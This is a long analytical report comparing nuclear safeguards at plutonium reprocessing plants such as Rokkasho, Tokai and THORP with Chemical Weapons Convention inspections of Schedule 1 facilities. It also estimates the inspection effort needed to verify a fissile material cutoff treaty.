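If a state removes plutonium solution from a tank or pipe, the liquid level will change somewhere. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied the level records of 25 tanks from chart recorders, whose pens drew lines on moving paper. The operator owned the recorders, but faking a transfer would have meant altering several charts consistently. Ehinger and Johnson consider the old plant easier to follow in this respect than its digital successors, because an inspector could see at a glance what was happening.

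At Rokkasho, the IAEA and Japan's government have their own pressure instruments on the 12 most important vessels, which can measure the volume of liquid to within 0.05 percent. For another 80 vessels, they receive a copy of the signal from the operator's instruments. Software compares the amount that leaves one tank with the amount that arrives in the next. If a transfer does not follow the expected pattern, the software can alert inspectors long before the next annual balance.

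Tank monitoring also supports near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator estimates the plant's contents often and without stopping production. Specialists began studying the method at Tokai in 1978, but the plant did not introduce it until 1991. The method is difficult because the plutonium keeps moving through the plant. At an agreed moment, the operator must declare how much is in every part of the plant, including pipes, pumps and evaporators whose contents nobody can measure directly. Inspectors and the operator try to choose a moment when most of the plutonium is in tanks they can check.

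Rokkasho's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, built scale models of the separation columns and the evaporator to work out how much plutonium the real equipment would hold. It still could not sample enough vessels at once for a proper monthly check, so inspectors planned smaller checks about every ten days instead. The plant also has 142 neutron detectors on the sealed cabinets where it makes MOX powder. Kuperman and colleagues report a total uncertainty of about 6 percent for this system, so it can quickly show where the plutonium is but not exactly how much there is.

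### Samples and the shared laboratory

Inspectors also need to know that a sample came from the tank they chose. At Rokkasho, small containers travel to the sampling points and back through air-driven tubes at 20 metres a second. Sensors along the route record when each container passes, which makes it harder to swap one. The samples then go to a laboratory at the plant, where inspectors can get results sooner and analyse larger amounts than if they sent dried samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna.

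Sharing this laboratory saved money but raised doubts about independence. Kuperman and colleagues say the IAEA shares it with the plant's operator and warn that this could allow tampering. Ehinger and Johnson instead describe it as a joint laboratory of the IAEA and the Japanese state. Even on their account, inspectors depend partly on the government they are checking, so the IAEA needs separate control over its samples, instruments and software.

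The other shared equipment raises the same concern. Inspectors must be able to show that nobody has altered the data, and the operator should not see the inspectors' results before declaring its own. Most of Rokkasho's monitoring systems originally had few of these protections, and adding them was expensive. After this experience, Ehinger and Johnson recommended that operators, states and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible.

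### Why inspectors need to be there before the plant opens

Once a reprocessing plant starts work, its main cells become so radioactive that inspectors may never be able to go back in. The IAEA had little influence on the design of the Tokai reprocessing plant and found that it did not understand the plant well enough. In 1987 it began a programme of improvements at Tokai that lasted about ten years, but by then it was too late to fix some problems. For example, officials concluded that an acceptable automatic sampling system would be too intrusive and expensive to install.

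The IAEA started work on Rokkasho in the same year, well before construction began in 1993. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission met in a forum on how to safeguard such a large plant. Inspectors later checked the pipework before workers closed the cells, and helped calibrate nearly 100 vessels so that they could trust the volume readings.

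The early start did not prevent every mistake. Japan Nuclear Fuel built a full copy of the input accountability tank to test it in advance, but when staff tried out the real tank, they found that air was collecting under metal sleeves around the measuring tubes and distorting the pressure readings. The company had to cut the sleeves away, at considerable cost. Its contracts made other design changes difficult, and the IAEA did not know at first exactly what it would need.

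Rokkasho ended up with more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. The plant is far from Vienna, which made automatic equipment more attractive. Ehinger and Johnson nevertheless call knowledgeable, well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource. They also wanted fewer cameras in future because inspectors spent so much time reviewing the pictures.

### Plutonium that went missing on paper

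Kuperman and colleagues collected cases in which plants lost track of many bombs' worth of plutonium. The following cases are evidence about safeguards because inspectors took months or years to explain them, though nobody showed that any of them was diversion.

The first case was at a MOX fuel plant at Tokai, separate from the reprocessing plant. Soon after it opened in 1988, plutonium began to stick inside its sealed cabinets. The operator and American specialists built a system to measure this hold-up from outside, with an uncertainty of about 15 percent. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was stuck in the equipment, the measurements were too uncertain for the IAEA to rule out the loss of at least one SQ.

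The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open, and the operator refused. The dispute went unresolved until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made it public in 1994. The operator then agreed to shut the plant, recover the plutonium and install new equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, but not below one SQ. The goal was to detect a loss of this material within one month, but this partial answer came more than two years after the public disclosure.

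The Tokai reprocessing plant had a larger gap. In January 2003, Japan said the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the reactors' figures had predicted. This was about 25 SQ, or nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium it was thought to have handled. A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, which was still more than seven SQ. It attributed 106 kg of the original gap to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the hulls. Kuperman and colleagues question how Japan could know these amounts so precisely when plutonium in waste is difficult to measure.

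In 2005 the operator of the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in England, discovered a leak from a pipe that fed one of its accountancy tanks. About 83 cubic metres of solution had escaped, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 SQ. The leak had gone unnoticed for about eight months. The company's safeguards department saw the first sign of it, an unusual shipper-receiver difference, but staff took another month to find the leak.

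THORP is the most worrying case for defenders of safeguards because its equipment was supposed to be among the best. In 2001, the operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, announced that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. After the leak, the operator said the system had never been meant to track material in anything like real time. Euratom had access to the accounts and had the same one-month goal as the IAEA, but it did not raise the alarm either.

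### Can inspectors safeguard such a plant at all?

Kuperman and colleagues conclude that safeguards cannot come close to giving timely warning that one bomb's worth of plutonium is missing, even in a country as cooperative as Japan. They argue that if the world considers an undetected loss unacceptable, it should not allow more of these plants, or larger ones, until inspectors can meet their own goals. They expect little progress soon, partly because the IAEA's expected uncertainty in a reprocessing plant's accounts was 1 percent in both 1990 and 2001.

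Defenders reply that accountancy was always meant to be used with other measures. Seals, cameras and tank monitoring may let inspectors detect plutonium leaving its normal route, however large the error in the annual balance. The IAEA also assesses the country as a whole. Once it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may relax some checks at declared plants, because a country that diverted material would need a hidden facility to process it. According to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a paper from the plant's operator and the American branch of the French company Orano, the IAEA approved this "integrated" approach for Rokkasho in June 2008.

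Critics and defenders largely agree about the statistics. Johnson produced the critics' best-known figure and also helped design the measures meant to compensate for it. The two sides disagree about how much those measures add, and the defenders have no comparable figure for this. Ehinger and Johnson explain what each instrument does, but they do not estimate the chance that all of them together would catch the loss of 8 kg.

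The case for tank monitoring is fairly strong. Software that compares each transfer with the next tank's contents should detect a leak like the one at THORP, and after that accident the operator recommended a system to track material promptly. But deliberate diversion would be harder to detect than a leak, because a state might falsify the operator's signals or remove small amounts through an unmonitored route. Kuperman and colleagues note that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras or seals to cover.

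State-level analysis is a weaker defence at a reprocessing plant than at most other sites. A state that diverted spent fuel would still need a hidden reprocessing plant, which inspectors might find, but a state that diverted separated plutonium would not. Cochran estimates that it could turn enough plutonium for several bombs into metal within a few days, using a small shielded room. Kuperman and colleagues add that the state could send the plutonium to another country. The IAEA would have to be very confident that it could find even a small workshop before it relaxed its checks on the plutonium.

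In 2009 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, suggested replacing the constant presence of inspectors at commercial plants with random visits at short notice, to make a worldwide treaty affordable. Operators would not know when inspectors might arrive, but detection would be slower. All these arrangements also need the operator's help. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards considered full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important condition for success, and inspectors could not count on that in a state that was planning to cheat.

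Rokkasho has not yet operated commercially, so the argument remains untested there at that scale. Its safeguards took effect on 31 March 2006, and test operations began that year, but trouble with the furnace that turns waste into glass interrupted the tests for about three and a half years. The plant was originally due for completion in 1997, but Japan Nuclear Fuel had postponed it 27 times by May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The official target was then the end of March 2027, but the governor of the surrounding prefecture said that the plant would "definitely be delayed" again. In June the company finished its explanations to the nuclear regulator, according to the headline of Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). It still needed the regulator's approval and wanted to leave the final furnace test until after the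 plant was complete.

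## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention limit and inspect Schedule 1 production?

A large reprocessing plant handles so much plutonium that ordinary measurement errors can hide several bombs' worth. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem for Schedule 1 chemicals by keeping the plants small. A state may make only limited amounts of these chemicals, mostly at one plant called the single small-scale facility (SSSF). The treaty also limits the size of that plant's equipment. Inspectors check that the state stays within these limits.

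Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex allows states to make, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. Protection means defence against chemical weapons, such as testing whether a gas mask works against the real agent. A state must also limit the types and amounts to what it can justify for the purpose. The full text of the annex is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, under the title *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

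### How much a state may make, and where

A state as a whole may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in any year. Without the yearly limit, a state could make a tonne, use it up and make another. The yearly limit covers new production, imports and anything the state withdraws from old weapons stocks. According to the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025), these withdrawals totalled only about 2.9 tonnes before the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

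No reaction vessel in the SSSF may be larger than 100 litres, and all the vessels above 5 litres may have a combined volume of at most 500 litres. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously, so staff have to work in separate batches.

Part VI also permits some production outside the SSSF:

| Where a state makes the chemicals | Permitted purpose | Limit per year | Number of sites | Subject to declaration and inspection |
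|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSSF | All four purposes | The state's one-tonne ceiling | One | Yes |
| Protective facility | Protection | 10 kg | One | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | No fixed limit | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g each | No fixed limit | No |

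The word "single" therefore refers only to the SSSF, and a country can have other Schedule 1 sites. Twenty-four states had declared a total of 28 facilities at the end of 2024. At least 20 of those states must have had only one, but a few had more. The total excludes the small laboratories.

The laboratory exemption does not cover protective work. A defence laboratory must use a declared facility to make even one gram of nerve agent for testing equipment. For other work, the exemption spares universities and drug companies much paperwork at little risk. A thousand exempt laboratories, each working just below its limit, would together make less than 100 kg a year, which would still count towards the state's one-tonne ceiling. But the OPCW does not check these laboratories and relies on each government to control them.

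States can also add chemicals to Schedule 1, and additions took effect on 7 June 2020. The OPCW (2020) explained that the existing declaration rules in Part VI would apply to the new entries. A site that had been making one of these chemicals without any special duties could become a Schedule 1 facility without changing its equipment.

### What a state must report

At least 180 days before it opens an SSSF, a state must give the OPCW the plant's exact location, a detailed technical description, an inventory of the equipment and detailed diagrams. It must also conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW before the plant begins work. This agreement follows a standard model and sets out the inspection procedures for that site. The state must give another 180 days' notice of any later change to what it has declared.

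Once the plant is running, the state reports on it twice a year. At least 90 days before each new year, it forecasts how much of each chemical the plant will make and for what purpose. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports how much the plant made and by what method, which precursors it used, how much it consumed or shipped, and the largest amount it held at any time. Inspectors can later compare the forecast with the result, and the precursors with the product. A plant that used far more precursors than its output required would need to explain the difference.

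States mostly file these reports, but sometimes late. Three states missed the 2 October 2025 deadline for their 2026 forecasts, and all three filed later (OPCW, 2026). A late forecast is a minor fault in itself, but it gives inspectors less time to plan.

A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member of the convention, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. The only exception is for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a natural toxin, where they may give notice as late as the time of transfer.

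The sending and receiving states both report each Schedule 1 transfer, so the OPCW can compare their accounts. Seventeen states declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and in 28 of them both sides had notified and declared the shipment. This check works much less well for Schedules 2 and 3, where trade is far larger. The two sides' declarations for 2023 differed on 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold. OPCW staff can find out what happened in a single Schedule 1 case, but they also have to follow up these hundreds of discrepancies, most of which may be innocent differences in record-keeping.

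### What inspectors check on site

The initial inspection compares the new plant with its declaration and confirms that the reaction vessels are within the limits. The OPCW's 2014 fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections* describes the standard procedure for later routine inspections. The OPCW picks the site from a confidential schedule and gives the state at least 24 hours' notice. The state must bring the inspectors to the site within 12 hours of their arrival in the country, and the plant's staff then brief them for up to three hours. For Schedule 1 facilities, the OPCW decides how long the inspection lasts.

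Inspectors give a day's notice, compared with two hours for a cascade hall at an enrichment plant. In a day, an operator could remove a container or a small piece of equipment, but would have more trouble making several years of records, stocks and declarations agree.

Inspectors record the main equipment and activity in each room of the plant, using the report form in the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016). They compare the equipment with the declared inventory. They then weigh some or all of the containers of Schedule 1 chemicals, subtract the weight of the empty containers and compare the result with the plant's records.

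Inspectors also calculate a material balance, as nuclear inspectors do, but they must also subtract whatever the plant has consumed. The form covers the three previous years and the current year to date, so the accounts have no gap even when visits are two or three years apart. Measurement is far easier than at a reprocessing plant because the quantities are small. A 1 percent error would be 30 grams at a plant with 3 kg of a chemical and 10 kg at the one-tonne ceiling, compared with 80 kg of plutonium a year at Rokkasho.

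Consumption is the hardest entry in these accounts to verify because inspectors cannot weigh a chemical that staff have used up in an experiment. They can instead look for contradictions in laboratory records, interview staff and take samples, but an operator could still record a stolen quantity as consumed.

Under Part VI, inspectors at an SSSF verify that the state has correctly declared the quantities it makes and that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the smaller declared facilities, they must also check that nobody makes undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals or diverts the declared ones. The difference may be slight in practice, because the report form directs inspectors to identify undeclared chemicals at an SSSF too.

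The OPCW describes its routine inspections as cooperative, not investigative. In 2024 its inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in their 200 industry inspections, which cover all three schedules and other chemical plants. They found issues that needed further attention in 11 inspections and recommended fuller declarations in 108. These results suggest that routine inspections mostly improve the paperwork. The results are consistent with declared plants obeying the rules, but inspectors who were not trying to investigate would also find few serious violations.

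### How a state protects its secrets

A defence laboratory may be willing to show inspectors how much nerve agent it has but want to keep secret what it has learned about protecting soldiers. The first safeguard for such secrets is that inspectors have free access to the Schedule 1 plant but not to the wider site around it.

Other arrangements control the information that inspectors collect. Each page of the report carries one of four classification levels, the highest being "highly protected", and the inspection team prints only one copy of the final report. Sensitive documents or photographs can stay at the plant in a sealed container. Inspectors list the contents and record the seal numbers, so they can consult the same material on the next visit without taking it to The Hague. Nuclear inspectors store their reference photographs of cascade halls in the same way.

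When the inspectors arrive, the government can refuse to let a piece of their equipment into the country. The team must list any such item on its report form, along with any equipment it had to leave behind or destroy. A state may also object to individual inspectors, except those it already knows to be part of a coming inspection. Government escorts accompany the team during the visit. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, guidance from India's National Authority, says the escorts' job includes protecting the facility's confidential information and clearing up the inspectors' doubts. If a state believes that the OPCW has leaked its secrets, the convention provides for a commission to settle the dispute.

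In return for these limits on inspectors, the final report must describe how well the state cooperated. Any inspector who disagrees with the team's findings can have a dissenting view attached, and the state's comments also go into an annex.

### How often inspectors come

Part VI bases the frequency and intensity of inspections on the risk from the chemicals, the plant and the work done there, rather than fixing a number. The 2014 fact sheet gives an average of two inspections a year for a single small-scale facility (SSSF) and one for other Schedule 1 facilities. At those rates, the 28 facilities declared by the end of 2024 would have received at least 28 inspections a year, but they received 11.

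The latest breakdown by schedule used here is for 2024. The final column divides the inspector days by the number of inspections.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

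Inspectors would therefore visit an average Schedule 1 facility about every two and a half years. That is much less often than the fact sheet suggests, but far more often than they visit an ordinary chemical plant, and each Schedule 1 visit takes more work.

The number of Schedule 1 inspections has been steady by design. Under guidelines from 2011, it should "remain stable" while the numbers in other categories can change. The OPCW's *Report on the Results of the Implementation of Policy Guidelines* (2022) lists 11 Schedule 1 inspections among the 241 industry inspections planned for 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic reduced the total to 80, a third of the plan, but the OPCW prioritized Schedule 1 facilities and still carried out 13 inspections there, including two at newly declared facilities. In the other three categories, it completed between 23 and 45 percent of the planned inspections.

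The total has not yet recovered. The OPCW (2025) set the number of industry inspections at 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but did not break them down by schedule. If Schedule 1 facilities again receive 11, they will account for about 5 percent of the 2026 inspections. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the conference that approved the budget, objected to the lower figure and urged the organisation to carry out all 241 inspections in 2027, as it had each year before the pandemic. The 2027 number may still change because the OPCW treated that year's budget as preliminary, and its Executive Council took a decision on a new draft in October 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's list of documents.

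### The British plant at Porton Down

The United Kingdom publishes enough detail to follow inspections there over nearly three decades. Its SSSF is at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records one Schedule 1 inspection in 2025, which ended without unresolved issues. The government sent its forecast for 2026 on 20 August 2025, about six weeks before the deadline.

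Britain had 23 Schedule 1 inspections between 1997 and 2025. Fifteen of them took place in the first 11 years, when two British organisations were declaring Schedule 1 activities. Only one organisation has declared them since 2010, and since 2015 inspectors have come every second year. Even in the early period, Britain never had more than two inspections in a year. The rate in the fact sheet therefore looks more like an upper estimate than Britain's actual rate.

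The British report also shows how much Schedule 1 work goes on outside the SSSF. In 2025, 11 organisations had individual licences to produce, possess or use these chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, and two of the licences covered production. Since only one British organisation submitted a Schedule 1 declaration that year, at least one of the licensed producers was probably working below the 100-gram limit, if it was producing anything. Licence holders report their production and use to the government each year, but the OPCW has no comparable information about them. This arrangement is reasonable in a country that enforces its own law, but it gives no protection against a government that wants to cheat.

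### Why a small plant is easier to verify

The annex does not explain its limits, but comparing them with earlier programmes shows their effect. The eight states that declared chemical weapons stockpiles had more than 70,000 tonnes of the most serious category, an average of nearly 9,000 tonnes each, though the amounts varied widely. If a state secretly made an extra tonne a year at its SSSF and inspectors came only every two and a half years, it would have 2.5 extra tonnes by the next visit, or about 0.03 percent of that average. Inspections can be infrequent because a violation at one plant would take a long time to produce a large arsenal.

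The vessel limits leave the state with no large plant that it could quickly turn to weapons production. An oversized vessel is also easier to recognise than a false entry in the accounts. However, the limits do not enforce the one-tonne ceiling by themselves. Staff could in principle exceed it by running many batches, so inspectors still have to check quantities.

This approach works against stockpiles for war but not against small attacks. A few kilograms of nerve agent could kill many people, and every SSSF can legally make far more than that. The treaty allows this despite the risk so that states can develop defences.

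States could keep the remaining plants small only once the large ones were gone. Fourteen states declared 97 former chemical weapons production facilities. By the end of 2023, the OPCW had certified that the states had destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to permitted uses. The convention's definition of a weapons production facility expressly excludes the SSSF, which would otherwise have to be destroyed or converted too.

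An enrichment plant cannot follow the same model because a capacity limit low enough to rule out a bomb would leave it unable to supply even one power reactor. By the Princeton researchers' figures, a plant just big enough for one reactor would have a capacity of about 133 tonnes of separative work a year, roughly a quarter of the capacity of the unit that could make 17 significant quantities (SQ) a month in their scenario. With a comparable supply of low-enriched uranium, the smaller plant could still make about four SQ a month.

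Protective research, by contrast, needs only small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals. Capping capacity works well for verification when the permitted uses need much less of the product than a violation would. Otherwise, inspectors must monitor a plant already large enough for a violation, and they must detect misuse quickly.

### Are inspectors looking in the wrong place?

A state that wanted thousands of tonnes of nerve agent would build a plant and leave it out of its declaration, as Syria did with one production facility, rather than use a declared plant with only 500 litres of reaction vessels. On this view, the OPCW carries out its most intensive inspections at the sites where a serious violation is least likely, and a clean inspection of an SSSF provides almost no evidence about the rest of the country.

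There are still good reasons to inspect these plants. The SSSF has staff who know how to make and handle warfare agents, and it may hold a stock of those agents. It also gives the state a legal explanation for activities that would otherwise look suspicious, such as buying precursors. Without inspections, a government could use the plant to train people for a hidden programme or to explain away that programme's purchases. Regular inspections make the purchases harder to explain away, because each one has to fit the declared production.

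Inspectors count chemicals and equipment, so their counts would not show an experienced chemist leaving for another laboratory. They also cannot use a routine Schedule 1 inspection to look into the building next door, which is a serious limitation at a large defence site.

Inspectors therefore need to visit SSSFs often enough to keep states from using the legal exception as a cover for banned production. Eleven visits a year may be enough for that, but not to verify the whole ban. In 2024, 189 of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections were at other kinds of plant, which have larger equipment and no one-tonne ceiling. All of these inspections cover only declared sites. To look for a secret factory, another state would have to request a challenge inspection.

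## Did having few sites make inspection cheaper?

Checking only the most sensitive sites would save the OPCW about nine-tenths of the time it spends on industry inspections. It would save nuclear inspectors only about a fifth of theirs, because a few reprocessing plants take more inspection time than hundreds of power reactors. Inspection time therefore depends less on the number of sites than on what inspectors have to do at each one.

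### Effort at each kind of site

*Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (Fishbone and Sanborn, Brookhaven National Laboratory, 1994) estimates the inspection effort needed to verify a worldwide ban on making plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. Its planning values are based on the IAEA's experience. For each kind of plant, it adds up the effort for the annual inventory, the checks between inventories, and the checks on material entering or leaving. The table gives person-days of inspection (PDIs) per year.

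| Operating facility | Annual inventory | Interim checks | Checks on material flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactor (the usual power reactor) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Centrifuge enrichment plant | 25 | 10 | 44 | 79 |
| Plant making low-enriched uranium fuel | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Modern, automated MOX fuel plant | 60 | 165 | 165 | 390 |
| Older MOX fuel plant | 60 | 275 | 400 | 735 |
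| Large reprocessing plant | 60 | 275 | 600 | 935 |

The reprocessing figure of 935 person-days consists of 60 for the inventory, 25 for each of 11 interim checks, and three for each of 200 operating days. (The text of the 1994 study misprints the 25 as 5, but only 25 gives that total.) Nearly two-thirds of the effort goes to keeping inspectors at the plant continuously while it operates, which is necessary because the plant's plutonium is loose material that is hard to measure.

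One large reprocessing plant takes as much inspection as 104 light-water reactors or nearly 12 centrifuge plants. Automation cuts the inspection effort at a MOX plant almost in half, but even a modern MOX plant needs about five times as much as an enrichment plant.

The figures for individual plants are approximate. Durst and colleagues described an annual inventory at a large enrichment plant that took 50 person-days, twice Brookhaven's figure. Using their number would raise the enrichment total from 79 to 104 person-days, still much smaller than the total for reprocessing. A person-day can also mean anything from a short visit to a full shift, so two plants with the same total may take inspectors different amounts of time.

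### What a ban on making bomb material would need

President Clinton proposed such a ban in September 1993. Most states without nuclear weapons already accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, so Fishbone and Sanborn assumed that the new work would fall in eight states: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. They compared three ways of inspecting about 650 facilities there:

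- **Full coverage:** inspectors apply ordinary IAEA safeguards to all civil nuclear facilities.
- **Sensitive plants only:** inspectors apply the same standards, but only at enrichment and reprocessing plants and wherever the states store or process newly made plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- **Narrower checks:** states declare nearly all their nuclear facilities, but inspectors concentrate on what the sensitive plants produce and where it goes, and they check less intensively.

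| Type of facility | Number | Full coverage (PDIs) | Sensitive plants only (PDIs) | Narrower checks (PDIs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants | 34 | 15,715 | 15,715 | 5,290 |
| Enrichment plants | 24 | 1,290 | 1,290 | 756 |
| Power and plutonium-production reactors | 355 | 3,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Other facilities | 242 | 8,102 | 5,870 | 2,250 |
| Total | 655 | 28,975 | 22,875 | 8,296 |

Removing all 355 reactors and some other facilities from routine inspection saved only 21 percent of the inspection effort. The reactors made up more than half of the facilities but took about as much effort as four large reprocessing plants. Fishbone and Sanborn put reprocessing at 52 percent of the effort under full coverage, 65 percent with sensitive plants only, and 63 percent with narrower checks. The numbers in their table give slightly higher shares.

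The number of sites can have little effect on how much inspection effort a country requires. The United States had 289 facilities in the database and India had 32. If inspections covered only the sensitive plants and their products, the United States would need 2,875 person-days a year, and India would need 2,833, nearly all of them at three large reprocessing plants. Pakistan, which had an enrichment plant but no large reprocessing plant in operation, would need 139.

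The narrower checks cut total inspection effort by 71 percent compared with full coverage. Part of that reduction came from no longer inspecting reactors, but the total was also 64 percent lower than with full safeguards at the sensitive plants alone. At a large reprocessing plant, effort fell from 935 person-days to 300, mainly because inspectors would spend one person-day there on each operating day instead of three. At a centrifuge plant, it fell from 79 person-days to 42.

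### What the cheaper checks would give up

Fishbone and Sanborn chose the reduced values by judgment and did not assess whether any of their three approaches would be good enough. The low figure is therefore for a weaker check. Critics of reprocessing safeguards argue that even inspectors who are always present struggle to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. If they are right, an inspector who is there for one shift in three will probably miss more.

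A weaker check may still be reasonable in a state that already has nuclear weapons. Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues (1996), who updated the Brookhaven study under the same title, pointed out that the ban would cap existing arsenals. A state with hundreds of warheads would gain little from plutonium for one more, so inspectors could aim to detect only losses larger than one significant quantity (SQ), which is 8 kg of plutonium. That reasoning fails for a state with no bomb, where the first 8 kg matters most.

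*Verifying a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (Kile and Kelley, 2012) describes an unresolved choice between covering every state's whole nuclear industry and covering only a limited core of facilities. Kile and Kelley expect the outcome to depend partly on how much assurance negotiators want and what it would cost. Many of the proposals they reviewed would leave out plutonium still inside spent fuel, partly because checking it would take a lot of inspection. By Brookhaven's figures, leaving out the reactors is the smaller of the two available savings.

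### How far to trust the estimates

The 1996 update used both classified and public information and covered about 875 facilities. It raised the estimates to about 35,000 person-days for full coverage, 29,000 for sensitive plants only and 10,000 for narrower checks. About 90 percent of the increase in the full-coverage estimate came from reprocessing, largely because the new database listed more operating plants in Russia and China. The percentage savings hardly changed, at 18 percent for inspecting only sensitive plants and 71 percent for the narrower checks.

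A separate IAEA study provides a check on the first of these results. Dougherty and colleagues report that it found leaving out reactors and spent fuel would save about a quarter of the effort. Its estimate for thorough inspection, 25,400 person-days, was lower than Brookhaven's, perhaps because Brookhaven had a more complete list of facilities.

These totals depend heavily on how many reprocessing plants are running. The 1994 study assumed 16 large ones, and the update's summary gave 19. Both sets of researchers expected some to close before a treaty took effect, and by 2012 only five commercial plants were operating worldwide. If five of the original 16 were running and the 11 closed plants still needed 30 person-days each, full coverage would take about 19,000 person-days, and covering only the sensitive plants would take about 12,900. The saving from visiting fewer kinds of site would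 rise from a fifth to a third, which is still much less than the saving from weaker checks.

The cost estimates are less reliable than the person-day figures. Brookhaven divided the IAEA safeguards department's 1993 budget of $65 million by its roughly 8,200 person-days of inspection to get a rate of about $8,000 per person-day. That rate includes headquarters work, equipment and inspectors' time, and some of those costs would not rise in proportion to the number of visits. At this rate, the 1994 estimates were about $230 million a year for full coverage, $184 million for sensitive plants only and $66 million for narrower checks. The IAEA's study implied about $5,600 per person-day, and Dougherty and colleagues could not explain the difference.

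Even the cheapest approach, which used narrower checks, would have doubled the IAEA's inspection work. The agency had about 200 inspectors in 1993, and Fishbone and Sanborn calculated that it would need 204 more for the narrower checks or 711 more for full coverage. Recruiting and training that many people would have taken time, however much governments were willing to pay.

The 1994 study left out any search for undeclared sites. The update added a possible programme of 24 challenge inspections a year, three in each of the eight states. If each took ten inspectors 12 days, the total would be 2,880 person-days, or about a tenth of the routine effort at sensitive plants and their products. Each inspection would cost just under $1 million, and sealing off a site around the clock could double the number of inspectors. These estimates assume a fixed number of visits, so they give little indication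 of what it would take to find a well-hidden plant.

### Saving effort by looking more widely

The IAEA can do less work at ordinary facilities if it knows more about the whole country. In a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency may reach a "broader conclusion", after several years of close scrutiny, that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then apply integrated safeguards, a combination of measures that reduces some routine inspections.

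At power reactors, inspectors usually aim to detect any diversion of spent fuel within three months, in case there is a hidden plant that could reprocess it. Once they are confident that no such plant exists, they can extend the goal to a year and stop the quarterly visits. Under Brookhaven's planning values, that would cut inspection time per reactor from nine person-days a year to about five.

In 2004, Xerri and Nackaerts estimated that integrated safeguards would save about 20 percent of inspection effort at reactors and plants making low-enriched fuel, but only about 5 percent of inspection effort overall. In 2024, the IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 71 of the 75 states with a broader conclusion, according to JAEA. In a 2026 statement, the EU still counted 75 states with a broader conclusion and said the IAEA was continuing to evaluate another 63.

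A statistical analysis published in 2024 estimated the effect from the IAEA's annual figures for 1980 to 2022, using regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding the other measured factors constant. In the two models with the most variables, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days of inspection a year, while a larger number of enrichment and reprocessing plants was associated with more inspection. The third model kept only the strongest variables, and the number of these plants was not among them.

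The total number of facilities had no clear relationship with person-days of inspection in the one model that included it. This fits Brookhaven's finding that the kind of plant matters more than the number of sites. When the analysis counted inspections instead of person-days, the simplest model included the total number of facilities but not the enrichment and reprocessing plants. More sites may therefore mean more visits, while sensitive plants may make visits longer or require more inspectors.

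The figure of 176 person-days a year is too high to be the saving in a typical state. A state would need 44 light-water reactors to save that much by dropping quarterly visits, and many states under integrated safeguards have few nuclear facilities or none. Across 71 states, the savings would total about 12,500 person-days a year, not far below the 14,777 days that IAEA staff spent in the field in 2024.

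The data contain only one observation a year, and most of the variables rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. For example, the number of states with an Additional Protocol grew alongside the number under integrated safeguards. The models linked each new Additional Protocol to an increase in effort about as large as the reduction from integrated safeguards. Since a state needs the protocol first, the net reduction may be small. The analysis also had no figures for individual states, which would have shown whether effort fell where the rules changed.

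The regression also unexpectedly linked more remote data connections to slightly more inspection, even though the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring had saved about 277 person-days in 2010. Inspectors may have used the time they saved for other work, or the agency may have installed the equipment where its workload was already growing.

### What the inspectorates spend now

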